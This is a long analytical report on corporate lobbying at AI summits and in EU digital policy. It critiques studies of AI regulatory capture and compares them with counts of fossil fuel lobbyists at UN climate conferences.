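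Proving that the Paris initiative changed the omnibus would require, as with the summit declarations, inside testimony and successive drafts, in this case the Commission's drafts from before and after February 2025. It would also require some reason to think that the Commission would not have made the change anyway. Draghi, Berlin, Washington and the American companies were all pushing the same way, so it may be impossible to isolate one coalition's influence.

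The companies don't deny that they lobby. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus and a member of the European Tech Creators, said that if their meetings were a lobbying exercise, it was one "for successful Europe". Mensch argued that AI moves so fast that in two years "it might already be too late". DigitalEurope said in *Digital omnibus* (2026) that the package addressed problems it had raised for years, such as duplicate portals for reporting incidents, but was "largely an administrative clean-up". This suggests that industry did not dictate the whole text, although a lobby group has little reason to call any concession sufficient. DigitalEurope (2026) also objected to Corporate Europe Observatory's portrayal of it as mainly a voice for the largest technology companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond to the allegations about the omnibus, according to the Business and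 Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page that collects companies' replies.

The Commission presents the omnibus as a simplification meant to improve competitiveness. It has also defended von der Leyen's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. Siemens belongs to the European Tech Creators, but the Commission says that it sees no conflict of interest and that the post is unpaid.

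### Dublin

When Ireland hosted its summit in October 2026, it was also chairing the member states' talks on the Digital Omnibus, and Carolan said the talks were in their final stages. Executives and business groups, who had 37 of the 45 speaking slots, therefore spent the day with ministers from the government chairing those talks. Negotiators had already agreed in May to delay the AI Act, so the summit can't explain that delay. The open questions apparently concerned the rest of the Omnibus, which includes changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

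At least one of the companies on stage, Meta, had lobbied Ireland months before the summit. In a paper for the Irish presidency, quoted by LobbyControl, Meta complained that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook" and a pause on upcoming digital laws. The paper is public because the Irish government published the submissions to its consultation online.

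The Irish government's stated reason for the event was competitiveness. It also had a financial reason to stay on good terms with its guests, since Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of the country's corporation tax in 2025, according to Carolan. Ministers who worried about that revenue would take the companies' calls even without a summit. The Commission's position on regulation differed from the American one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner due to open the event, had said the month before that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite resistance from Washington.

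For Dublin, the drafts to compare are those Ireland circulated before and after 14 October, although Ireland, as chair, can't impose a text on the other governments or on the Parliament. The companies' returns under Ireland's lobbying law could at least show whom they approached. The returns for September to December are due in January 2027 and should name any Irish minister the companies lobbied at the summit. They won't cover conversations with the European commissioners, who are not officials under Irish law.

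## Studies of corporate capture in news reports and interviews

Official registers record only part of the contact between companies and governments, so researchers have also looked for corporate influence in news reports, interviews and government documents. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is the study most closely tied to the AI summits. The team coded 100 news articles, three-quarters of them from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They found 249 instances of "capture mechanisms", or ways companies can bend regulation towards their own interests. This total counts how often the coders saw such conduct in the news and does not measure how much influence the companies had.

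### The 27 mechanisms

A group of seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. From their notes, and from earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, the team drew up a classification of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy (4) | Lobbying; private meetings outside the channels that lobbying laws cover; political donations; economic threats against governments |
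| Conflicting involvement (3) | The "revolving door" between government and industry jobs; helping to write rules without a legal mandate; officials' stakes in companies they oversee |
| Market influence (4) | Setting standards through friendly consortia; setting them through market dominance; enlisting small firms to oppose a policy; economic threats against competitors |
| Elusion of law (6) | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting them; moving development or labour elsewhere; exploiting weak jurisdictions; retaliating against whistleblowers or authorities; bribery |
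| Epistemic and discourse influence (10) | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; public campaigns; hype; playing the victim; playing down harms; speculative studies; "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of ethics without doing much about it); governments adopting industry's framing; presenting private interests as public ones |

This checklist is useful for studying a summit because a guest list wouldn't show most of these things. But many of the mechanisms fall well short of capture in the strict sense, since a company can sponsor an event without changing what a government does. The New Delhi satellite event with Google and Amazon among its sponsors would probably count as an instance, although civil society was by far the largest group there.

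Breaking copyright law also counts as corporate capture, under "elusion of law". This doesn't show that the company controls the regulator, though it may be serious misconduct. Even an article about a regulator suing a company over antitrust could count, although the regulator is doing its job.

The label for governments that adopt industry's framing is the hardest to interpret because it fits any minister who repeats positions that industry favours and dismisses the alternatives, wherever those positions came from. France and India both had their own economic reasons to talk about growth and innovation at their summits, so a coder could correctly apply the label to either government without knowing whether any company had persuaded it.

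### How the team chose the articles

The team tested the classification on the first set of 25 articles, which they drew at random from a pool of 100. The pool consisted of stories that the researchers had shared in a private forum because they concerned AI regulation and capture, so the pool itself wasn't random.

The second set has 75 articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and was meant to reduce this bias. The team searched Google News for "artificial intelligence policy" together with "usa", "eu" or "uk", in three periods:

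- October 2023 to February 2024, around Bletchley and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act
- April to June 2024, around Seoul
- January to March 2025, around Paris

The searches returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters stories with at least one of 17 terms in the title, which left 683 articles. They chose Reuters because it had ranked first in a rating of 11,520 news sites. They then read the titles to narrow the set to 181 articles, and sampled 26 from the first period, 16 from the second and 33 from the third.

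The 17 terms included eight company names, "Musk", "CEO", "antitrust", "rule", "regulat*" (which matches words such as "regulation" and "regulator"), "summit" and "AI Act", but not "union", "workers", "rights" or "safety". A story about a rights group persuading a parliament to tighten a law would have been included only if its title contained one of the 17 terms. The sample therefore leans towards disputes between companies and regulators, which probably helps explain why breaches of the law are so common in the results.

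The search terms also included no summit host except Britain, although "eu" would have picked up some French stories. The paper doesn't report how many of the 75 articles were about a summit. Each summit lasted two days and each period three to five months, so many of the articles were probably about something else. In a summary on their lab's website, Birhane and colleagues say all 100 articles came from around the summits and the AI Act negotiations, but according to the paper, only the Reuters set did.

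### Two coders for each article

Two members of the team read each article separately. They recorded every mechanism they saw, any argument that seemed to justify it, and the passage that supported their choice. Before they discussed their answers, the two coders had:

- chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles
- agreed on at least one mechanism, but not all, for 44
- agreed on none for 35

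The two readers named exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles. An exact match is a demanding test, because they had 27 mechanisms to choose from and an article often contained two or three. The 35 articles in which they named no mechanism in common are a bigger problem, because both readers had worked with the same definitions.

The coders then went through every disagreement together and settled on a final list. Some differences were oversights. Others came from unclear definitions, as with an article that presented a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, as an attempt by Mistral to build closer ties with the German government. One coder labelled this economic coercion of a government and the other didn't. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat, and dropped the label.

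Discussion is a reasonable way to settle such cases, and the team left out any mechanism the two coders still couldn't agree on. But the count of 249 instances depends heavily on those discussions, and a different group of researchers, especially one less worried about corporate power, might get a very different total from the same 100 articles. Birhane and colleagues published their definitions and coding template, so other researchers could test this.

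### The results

The coders found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles (85%) and marked the other 11 as "no capture". Of the 249 instances, 170 came from the Reuters set and 79 from the first set, which had a quarter of the articles but almost a third of the instances. The most common categories were influence on public discourse and elusion of law.

The 85% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Nobody has applied the same scheme to Reuters stories about other subjects, such as drug or airline regulation, which might score just as high. The scheme also has no labels for influence by campaigners or unions, so it could not have shown whether they had more influence than companies.

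Forty-nine of the 100 articles contained an argument that the coders regarded as a justification for capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Red tape was more common in the first set (seven articles to six), while the innovation argument was more common in the Reuters set (ten to eight). National interest, which included warnings about falling behind in an "AI race", came third, and competitiveness came fourth.

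The coders recorded these arguments without testing whether they were true. DigitalEurope's complaint about duplicate portals for reporting incidents would presumably count as a red tape narrative even if the portals were duplicates.

The result most relevant to the summits is that the average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in the Paris period. This fits the view that Paris was the most corporate summit of the three, but the period also began just before Donald Trump returned to office. Elon Musk, whose name was one of the search terms, was then working for the new administration while running an AI company. A single article about that could include several mechanisms, such as a revolving door, a political donation and an official's stake in a company.

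The team could not separate the effect of the summit from the effect of the new administration, because the paper includes no articles from months without a summit. A separate count of stories unrelated to Washington would also have helped, but the paper doesn't have one. Birhane's own favourable account of the range of participants in Paris doesn't contradict the rise, because the team didn't code who attended.

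Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the study mainly descriptive, say that it doesn't try to quantify the extent of capture, and accept that the results can't show any effect on rules. A team member quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* also said that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. Yet the team concludes that policymakers ought to treat corporate influence as an emergency. That may be right, but the support for it has to come from the other research they review, because their own counts can't establish how far capture has gone.

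The university's page also reports as a finding that AI companies use methods similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The similarity partly results from the study's design, because the team used research on those industries to write the classification.

### Why lobbying almost disappears from the Reuters articles

Coders found lobbying in ten of the 25 articles in the first set (40%) but only two of the 75 in the Reuters set (3%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. They found the revolving door in 24% of the first set and 5% of the Reuters set.

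The 40% figure is partly a result of selection. People studying corporate capture will share articles about lobbying, so the figure mostly reflects what the researchers found worth discussing. It is almost no evidence of how common lobbying is in AI policy, or even in news about AI policy.

The 3% figure is a poor guide to what companies do and a better one to what a news agency reports. The first Reuters period covers the last months of the AI Act negotiations, when companies were lobbying intensively in Brussels and several national capitals. But news agencies mostly report public events, such as votes, lawsuits, product launches and speeches. A private meeting usually becomes news only after somebody obtains the documents, and those stories tend to come from investigative reporters and campaign groups.

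The figures for public arguments support this explanation. Coders found at least one justification for capture in similar shares of the two sets, 52% of the first and 48% of the Reuters set. Reuters can easily quote an executive who complains about red tape in a speech, but not one who makes the same complaint privately to a minister's adviser. News coding can therefore show which arguments companies and governments make in public around a summit, but it will miss most of the lobbying.

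The total of 249 combines these two very different sets. The figure of 170 instances in 75 Reuters articles is safer to quote, along with the search terms used to find them.

### Interviews about agenda-setting

Interviews can reveal some of what news reports miss. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, mostly about American policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers and six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four more worked in the EU or Britain. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

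Wei and colleagues use a stricter test of capture than Birhane's team. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this test, lobbying that fails isn't capture, and neither is a bad policy that a government adopted for its own reasons. The public interest is hard to define, however, and the interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation.

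Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Their main fear was weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older theory that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. That theory is also one explanation for the companies' interest in safety at Bletchley. One of the three thought it made no sense for models that cost a billion dollars to train, because the cost already keeps most competitors out.

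The channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most were:

- agenda-setting: 15 of 17 interviews
- advocacy, including private meetings and dinners: 13
- influence on academic research: 10
- information management, meaning withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones: 9
- the status of executives and technical experts: 7
- influence on the media: 7

The interviewer showed interviewees a table of mechanisms to choose from, and they could add their own. The numbers therefore reflect which mechanisms these experts considered important, not how often companies used each one or whether it worked.

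The detail on agenda-setting is the most useful for understanding the summits. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China, and held workshops that steered attention towards some risks and away from others. Companies also moved debates into technical detail, where they know far more than officials and where groups without engineers struggle to take part. One European interviewee thought the earliest stage, before anyone has drafted a law, might be the most important, because the first framing determines much of what follows.

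Several interviewees also worried about voluntary safety policies. When a company publishes its own policy before governments have written rules, it gives governments a ready-made model, and one expert thought this "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The Seoul commitments, made a few months after these interviews, followed that pattern, since each company promised to set its own risk limits. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial and that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

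A few interviewees commented on access to events. One pointed out that a speaking invitation can work as a gift to an official, because it brings prestige but falls below the threshold of ethics rules. Another thought that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", which would give an executive some influence at a summit even without a speaking slot. A third recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. The sequence suggests that the aide may have arranged the second place, but the interviewee apparently had no evidence of this.

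All this evidence is about Washington in early 2024. Wei and colleagues warn that capture may take very different forms in international institutions, and a summit is unusual even among these because it has no permanent staff.

### Documents from an earlier EU law

*Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) relied instead on documents from freedom of information requests, the EU's Transparency Register, press coverage and reports by campaign groups. It studied the Digital Services Act, an EU law on how online platforms handle the content their users post, from 2019 to 2022. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were involved in both this law and the AI Act.

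The researchers looked for five strategies: direct access to officials, coalitions, mobilising users or business customers, public relations, and funding research or events. They found that direct access and coalitions were the most important. Based on earlier research, they expected platforms to send users messages opposing the law, but they found no sign of this.

Access depended partly on size. Google reported 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020, many of them with commissioners. When a trade group for holiday rentals asked to see Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, it met a less senior member of her staff instead. Being in industry was evidently not enough to get a meeting with a commissioner, which is another reason to be careful with counts that treat all companies alike.

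Apple seems to be the only technology company that Ursula von der Leyen met personally in the run-up to the proposal. They met in January 2020 at Davos, the yearly gathering of business and political leaders in Switzerland. The meeting appears in the register, so at least some private conversations at such events leave a record.

The coalitions were sometimes less independent than they looked. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft funded Allied for Startups, which presented itself as a voice for small firms and put out ten press releases on the EU's digital proposals in 2020. Someone counting a summit's participants could easily list such a group under start-ups, or even civil society.

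Agenda-setting began before the Commission published its draft law. In mid-2020, months earlier, a Google-funded study estimated that the law could cost Europe about €85 billion in economic output. Company representatives later repeated the argument about economic harm at panels in Brussels. These speakers were therefore part of a campaign already under way, and listing them would have revealed little about where the argument came from.

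Spotify and other companies that depended on Apple's app store formed their own coalition to ask for stricter rules. A rise in industry's share of meetings can therefore mean more pressure for stricter rules as well as for weaker ones.

Gorwa and colleagues did not try to measure whether any of this changed the law, and suspect that isolating the effect may be impossible because so many companies, governments and campaigners were trying to shape the same text. They also warn that groups that monitor lobbying tend to write about the cases where companies seem to have won. Kausche and Weiss argue more confidently, in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, that platforms quietly shaped the options policymakers chose from, and that a law meant to limit the platforms' power ended up confirming it.

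### Studies of texts and speakers

Some recent studies come closer to coding what governments agree on and who takes part, but each leaves out something needed to test the summits. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analyses 13 documents on AI from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, and the team used software to search all 13 for recurring topics. None of the documents is a summit declaration, probably because the team chose documents from established international bodies. The same hand-coding would work well on the four summit declarations, but they are too few and too short for the software to add much.

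*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) covers participation in declarations and high-level meetings by country, not by sector. It reports a "glaring absence" of leadership from countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but describes India's turn as host as a hopeful sign.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) studies the language of AI executives and links a change in it to the summits' move from safety to "action". It presents the Paris summit as the moment other countries rallied to the new American administration's position. The timing of the French preparations and the American refusal to sign the summit's declaration make this doubtful.

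*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the closest model for a proper study of summit speakers. It examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and looks for assumptions about AI that had become common ground. Because the hearings were public, a researcher can check which witness said what and whether senators took it up. The same method would work on a summit's public panels if the host published recordings, but not on the closed sessions where leaders meet executives.

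## The comparison with oil and gas lobbying at climate conferences

Three days before the Paris summit opened, William Burns, a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, wrote in *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that it was easy to view the big AI conferences as "little more than lobbying opportunities for corporations". He thought the fossil fuel industry had already turned the UN climate conferences into the same thing, and that the AI conferences differed only in having "fewer past achievements to their name". Burns gave no figures, and the article was a forecast, so it is better evidence that the comparison is popular than that it is accurate.

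Birhane and colleagues compare the industries' tactics rather than the conferences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, uses the oil industry as a cautionary example of companies withholding what they know about risks.

People who compare AI summits with UN climate conferences (COPs) may mean that industry attends in similar numbers, uses similar tactics or gets similar results. For COPs, there is good evidence about attendance, some about tactics and little about results.

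### How campaigners count fossil fuel lobbyists

The COP figures come from Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants to end polluting companies' influence over climate policy. Its researchers start from the *Provisional list of registered participants*, which the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) publishes at the start of each COP. The list names everyone registered except support staff, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). Participants have to state their employer, their relationship to it, their role and their delegation.

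Kick Big Polluters Out's *KBPO’s fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) describes the method. Researchers classify the entries line by line, a script flags lobbyists they identified in earlier years, and fact-checkers verify the results. A fossil fuel lobbyist is anyone who can reasonably be assumed to want to influence policy in the interests of the industry or one of its companies. In practice, the classification depends on the organisation:

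- A company counts if it has significant business in finding, extracting, refining, trading or transporting fossil fuels, or in selling electricity made from them.
- A trade association counts if fossil fuel companies have a significant part in running it, if it openly represents the industry, or if it has recently lobbied for the industry's positions.

Under this definition, a match on either the employer or the delegation is enough to count someone as a fossil fuel lobbyist. For example, an engineer from a solar company who attends with an oil association's delegation is counted.

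The coalition also used AI for COP29, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. Software searched the web for each organisation and passed the results to a language model, which classified the organisation as a fossil fuel lobbyist or not and listed its references. Investigators then checked all the results by hand.

Governments bring in many of the lobbyists. A "Party" badge is for members of a country's official delegation, and a "Party overflow" badge is for a government's additional guests. At COP30 in Belém, about 599 of the 1,602 lobbyists had overflow badges and 164 had government badges, according to Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025). If nobody is in both groups, governments brought in 48% of the lobbyists. For COP27, Global Witness, one of the groups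 behind the research, found that 29 countries had put 200 of the 636 lobbyists on their official delegations.

Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* points out that overflow delegates can't speak for the country. But they are officially part of the state delegation, and their badges don't show which company they work for.

### From Glasgow to Antalya

The table gives the coalition's counts since COP26. The counts for the first three conferences are in Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks*, which gives no participant total for COP26.

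| Conference | Fossil fuel lobbyists | All participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 | no matching total | – |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 | more than 24,000 | at most 2.7% |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 | 97,372 | 2.5% |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | 52,305 | 3.4% |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602 | about 42,000 (implied) | about 3.8% |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | no comparable count | 92,934 | – |

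The COP27 total comes from a separate Associated Press analysis, which PBS published. The coalition didn't state a total for COP30 but said the share was 12% higher than the year before. That makes the share 3.8%, which the coalition rounded up to one in 25, and implies a total of about 42,000 people.

Since COP28 in Dubai, the number of lobbyists at the climate conferences has fallen each year while their share of attendees has risen. Campaigners highlighted a record number of lobbyists at COP28 and a record share at COP30.

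The jump from 636 to 2,456 is the least reliable change in the table. COP28 was the first conference where participants had to disclose whom they represented, and Global Witness acknowledged that the rule exposed many lobbyists who would probably have gone unnoticed before. Earlier lists also left out the names of thousands of overflow participants, according to Carbon Brief. More lobbyists may really have gone to Dubai, where the phase-out of fossil fuels was a central issue, but the counts can't show how many more.

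The shares also depend on who is counted in the total. Carbon Brief classes 39,400 of the people registered to attend COP31 in person as "other/staff". If 1,602 lobbyists had registered for that conference, they would have been 1.7% of all participants, or 3.0% excluding that category.

For COP31, the coalition changed what it counted. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covers 103 companies and associations with especially poor scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates how companies lobby on climate policy. Their delegates, added up by badge type, total 501, or 0.5% of those registered. The analysis leaves out fossil fuel companies with better scores or no score, so the lower total doesn't mean that the number of lobbyists fell by two-thirds in a year. It also includes banks, food companies and three technology groups. Amazon, a company that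 critics complain about at AI summits, is one of the 103 and sent 12 people.

The coalition's COP31 analysis is narrow. It found only 31 people from its 103 groups on the official negotiating teams of all countries combined, while a separate count found 50 fossil fuel representatives in Italy's delegation alone. That was up from 12 the year before, according to *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026). The EU as a whole brought fewer fossil fuel lobbyists than before, which *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) attributes to campaigning.

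### Objections to the definition

The most obvious objection is that the definition of a fossil fuel lobbyist is too broad. The ten largest trade associations in the COP30 count supplied 483 of the 1,602 lobbyists, or 30%. The largest, with 148 people, was the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of almost every kind. Another, with 60, was Abeeólica, the Brazilian wind power association. It may have been counted because its members include oil companies that invest in wind farms, but few readers of a headline about fossil fuel lobbyists would think of the wind industry.

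The coalition replies that people choose which delegation to join. It argues that it lists only associations that publicly support fossil fuel interests, and that researchers aren't responsible for anyone's decision to accept an association's badge. This is a fair answer for the International Emissions Trading Association, whose 60 delegates included people from ExxonMobil, BP and TotalEnergies. It is less convincing for a wind power association, because the coalition's rules allow an association to qualify through the companies that help run it, whatever positions it takes.

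A company can also object that attending a COP isn't lobbying. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, said it went to COPs to discuss sustainable models and follow international debates, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Indigenous Environmental Network's *How thousands of fossil fuel lobbyists got access to UN climate talks*. The coalition assumes that anyone who applies to attend a COP is trying to influence the debate. That is probably true of most attendees, but the same assumption would also classify the campaigners as lobbyists.

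The count depends heavily on the definition used. The Associated Press looked for people at COP27 with any connection to fossil fuel industries and found close to 400, over a third fewer than the coalition did.

The coalition's figures are also probably too low, as it says itself. It leaves out banks, law firms and consultancies unless the overwhelming majority of their work is for the fossil fuel industry. It also relies on what participants declare, and many declare very little. *Transparency concerns at COP30*, by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, found that 54% of people in national delegations had not disclosed their type of affiliation or had chosen a vague category such as "Guest". Russia, Mexico, South Africa and Tanzania gave no affiliation for anyone with a Party badge, which would have made any lobbyist on their delegations very hard to identify.

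Some of the coalition's comparisons contain mistakes. For example, it wrote that fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30 received "two thirds more passes" than the 1,061 delegates from the ten most climate-vulnerable countries. By its own figures, they received 51% more. The researchers don't publish individuals' names but offer a list on request, so outsiders can check at least some of the classifications.

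### Why the percentages don't compare

Business had 82% of the speaking slots at Dublin, and fossil fuel lobbyists were 3.8% of the participants at COP30, but the two figures are not comparable. The Dublin figure covers only people on stage and includes every kind of business. The COP30 figure is a share of everyone on a list of tens of thousands and is meant to cover one industry. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show that Dublin was more than 20 times as corporate.

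No one seems to have compared the participants or speakers at AI summits with those at COPs. Comparing participants would require a list of everyone at an AI summit, with their employers and delegations, and a definition of an AI lobbyist as detailed as the coalition's definition of a fossil fuel lobbyist. The definition would have to settle whether to include people from a bank that uses AI, or from a start-up association that Google helps to fund. Comparing speakers would require counting the slots that oil and gas companies had on the official programme of a COP.

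The British list for the Bletchley Park summit included 34 technology companies, and estimates of attendance range from 100 to 150 people. As a rough estimate, if all 34 companies came and each sent one person, they made up at least 23% of those present, about six times the fossil fuel share at COP30. By this measure, the comparison with COPs understates the industry's share of attendance at AI summits.

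However, that result mostly reflects the size of the two events. Bletchley was a small closed meeting, while a COP is a small negotiation surrounded by a huge crowd that includes journalists, campaigners and staff. If AI lobbyists had made up the same share of New Delhi's 600,000 visitors as fossil fuel lobbyists did of COP30's participants, there would have been nearly 23,000 of them, but the handful of executives who met the prime minister would still have had more influence.

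The COP counts also don't test critics' claim that industry outnumbers civil society at AI summits. The coalition mostly compares lobbyists with the delegations of poor countries. Its closest comparison with civil society is its figure of 316 official indigenous representatives at COP28, about an eighth of the number of lobbyists. Campaigners attend COPs in large numbers and may well outnumber the fossil fuel lobbyists there, which someone could check using the UN's list.

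Nobody could produce a similar count of lobbyists for an AI summit, because the hosts publish much less about who attends. The missing information matters most for national delegations. At COP30, nearly half of the known lobbyists had government badges. If executives attend AI summits as members of national delegations, the British lists would show only the country, and every published count of industry attendees would miss them.

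### Similar tactics

There is stronger evidence that the two industries behave alike than that they attend in similar numbers. Both work through associations with neutral names. The International Emissions Trading Association brings oil companies to COPs, and the largest technology companies funded Allied for Startups in Brussels.

Both industries also pay for research. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier work on fossil fuel companies' ties to universities, which include seats on academic boards, endowments, advice on courses and leases of university land. AI companies fund doctoral programmes, employ professors part-time and sponsor the main academic conferences on the harm that algorithms do.

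Oil and gas companies and AI companies can both influence a summit without openly opposing its aims. The New Republic pointed out that fossil fuel companies don't usually influence climate talks by denying climate change or arguing loudly for more drilling. According to Transparency International, they promote carbon capture, bioenergy and gas as a "transition fuel", which would let them keep selling much of what they sell now. Voluntary commitments are probably the closest equivalent at AI summits, because they let a company support safety without giving regulators power over its products.

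Similar tactics are weak evidence that AI companies resemble oil companies in particular. Most regulated industries form associations, fund studies and hire former officials, and campaign groups do some of these things too. The pharmaceutical industry, which Birhane and colleagues also mention, may be a closer match. Governments want its products, regulators depend heavily on company data, and nobody is trying to phase the products out. Critics of AI summits seem to prefer the oil comparison partly because COPs are famous and easy to picture.

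### Whether lobbyists have changed climate agreements

The most direct research on results is *Fuelling Delay*, a report summarised in Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations*. Its researchers interviewed 39 climate negotiators, observers and academics, and watched proceedings at COP29 and at the 2025 mid-year talks in Bonn. They concluded that fossil fuel interests had influenced the process at four levels:

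- the convention's founding rules, which let individual countries block progress
- national politics, where the industry often sidelines civil society and independent experts
- the negotiating rooms, where delegates with industry links shape wording and ambition
- sponsored events at COPs, which promote reasons to keep using fossil fuels

Negotiators know who asked for which wording, so interviews with them are valuable, but the interviews can't show what would have happened without the lobbyists. The term "fossil fuel interests" is also broad and can include governments. Some governments earn much of their income from oil and would resist a phase-out even if no company sent lobbyists, so a concession to them isn't necessarily a result of lobbying. An organisation that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules may also find it easier to recruit interviewees who share its concerns.

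Transparency International's other main study, conducted with InfluenceMap, examined the climate policy positions of 466 companies and associations that had attended COP28, COP29 or both and were already in InfluenceMap's database. Since the start of 2024, 88% had not taken a clear position in support of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. On policies to shift away from fossil fuels, 27% were supportive, 41% were not and 32% were ambiguous. Among the companies most active on the subject, 54% were opposed.

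These figures show that the companies at COPs are divided, and that a hostile group lobbies harder than the rest. However, the figures cover positions on national and regional policies, not what anyone did at a COP. InfluenceMap can score companies because climate scientists have worked out roughly what cutting emissions requires. AI policy has no comparable benchmark, so anyone doing a similar study of the companies in Paris would first have to define good regulation.

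The agreements don't follow the number of lobbyists in any simple way. The coalition counted more fossil fuel lobbyists at COP28 than at any other conference, yet countries there agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. COP31 ended in 2026 without agreement on a planned "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The organisers of a rival People's Climate Summit complained that lobbyists' interests had won, Bianet's *COP31* (2026) reported.

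Campaigners could plausibly reply that companies send more people when more is at stake, and that the COP28 text would have been stronger without them. But if a strong text and a failed one can both be signs of lobbying, the outcomes can't show whether lobbying had an effect. Critics have the same difficulty with the changing agendas of the AI summits.

Research on countries gives some reason to think that delegation size matters. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* argues that larger national delegations have more chances to participate and influence the results, and that some countries send too few people to negotiate effectively. A COP runs many meetings in parallel, so a delegation of three misses most of them. The argument applies less well to companies, because an oil executive with an overflow badge can't speak for a country.

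A better test would compare countries' negotiating positions before and after they changed the number of lobbyists on their delegations. Italy's delegation went from 12 lobbyists to 50 in a year, but the EU negotiates as a bloc, so any change in Italy's own position would be hard to see.

### Treaty talks and voluntary declarations

Unlike AI summits, COPs take place under a treaty, and their decisions can affect what governments have to report, what they pay and what fuels they plan to burn. A company therefore has more to gain from changing a sentence in a COP decision than in a non-binding summit declaration. By this reasoning, lobbying at AI summits deserves less concern.

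Critics can answer that a company that wants to avoid rules would prefer a voluntary text. Without a treaty, there is also no permanent secretariat to publish a participant list, so AI summits are harder to monitor than climate conferences. *Commercial Influence on Political Declarations*, a commentary on UN health meetings, raises similar worries about declarations, noting that governments may put company representatives on their delegations and that negotiators have often finished the text before the meeting begins, as they have at AI summits.

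Lobbying a single government to block an agreement is an important route to influence at COPs but a much weaker one at AI summits. COP decisions need consensus, so an industry with one loyal government can stop almost anything. At the Paris AI summit, the other governments adopted the statement without the United States and Britain. An AI company that wanted to block a summit declaration would have to persuade the host or many governments.

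### Companies that ask for rules

Oil companies face a demand to phase out their main product, whereas no AI summit has considered phasing out AI, and most hosts have wanted more of it. Some AI companies also ask for regulation or accept specific limits, such as the shutdown mechanisms they promised in the Paris Call. Climate campaigners would not expect an oil company to offer governments a similar way to turn off its wells.

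The critics' best reply is that oil companies also support regulation in general terms. Transparency International says that BP, Chevron, Equinor, Shell and Petrobras all publicly back climate action in line with the science while opposing the policies needed to move away from fossil fuels. Only a minority of companies engaged with the Paris Agreement, but 89% of those supported it, and nearly half of the supporters came from high-emission sectors such as energy and mining. An AI company's support for regulation therefore means little until there is a particular rule to support or oppose. Mistral's campaign against duties in the EU's AI Act is better evidence of what it wanted than any summit pledge.

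This reply works well against general statements but less well against the shutdown promise, which is specific and could be expensive. It also overstates how united AI companies were in Paris. Oil companies differ too, but they all sell roughly the same product and lose money if people burn less of it.

Industry influence may be harder to detect at AI summits because there is no phase-out demand. At a COP, the host's official goal is to cut emissions, so a delegate who works against it stands out. In Paris and New Delhi, the hosts and the companies both wanted investment and growth, so a company that got what it wanted would have looked like a partner.

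### Who holds the knowledge

Governments can learn about climate change from university scientists, satellites and weather stations, so a climate conference without oil companies would lose little scientific knowledge. Governments know much less about the most advanced AI models, because a few companies build them and control access to them. If those companies were absent from an AI summit, governments might not learn about a dangerous capability until after the model was on sale.

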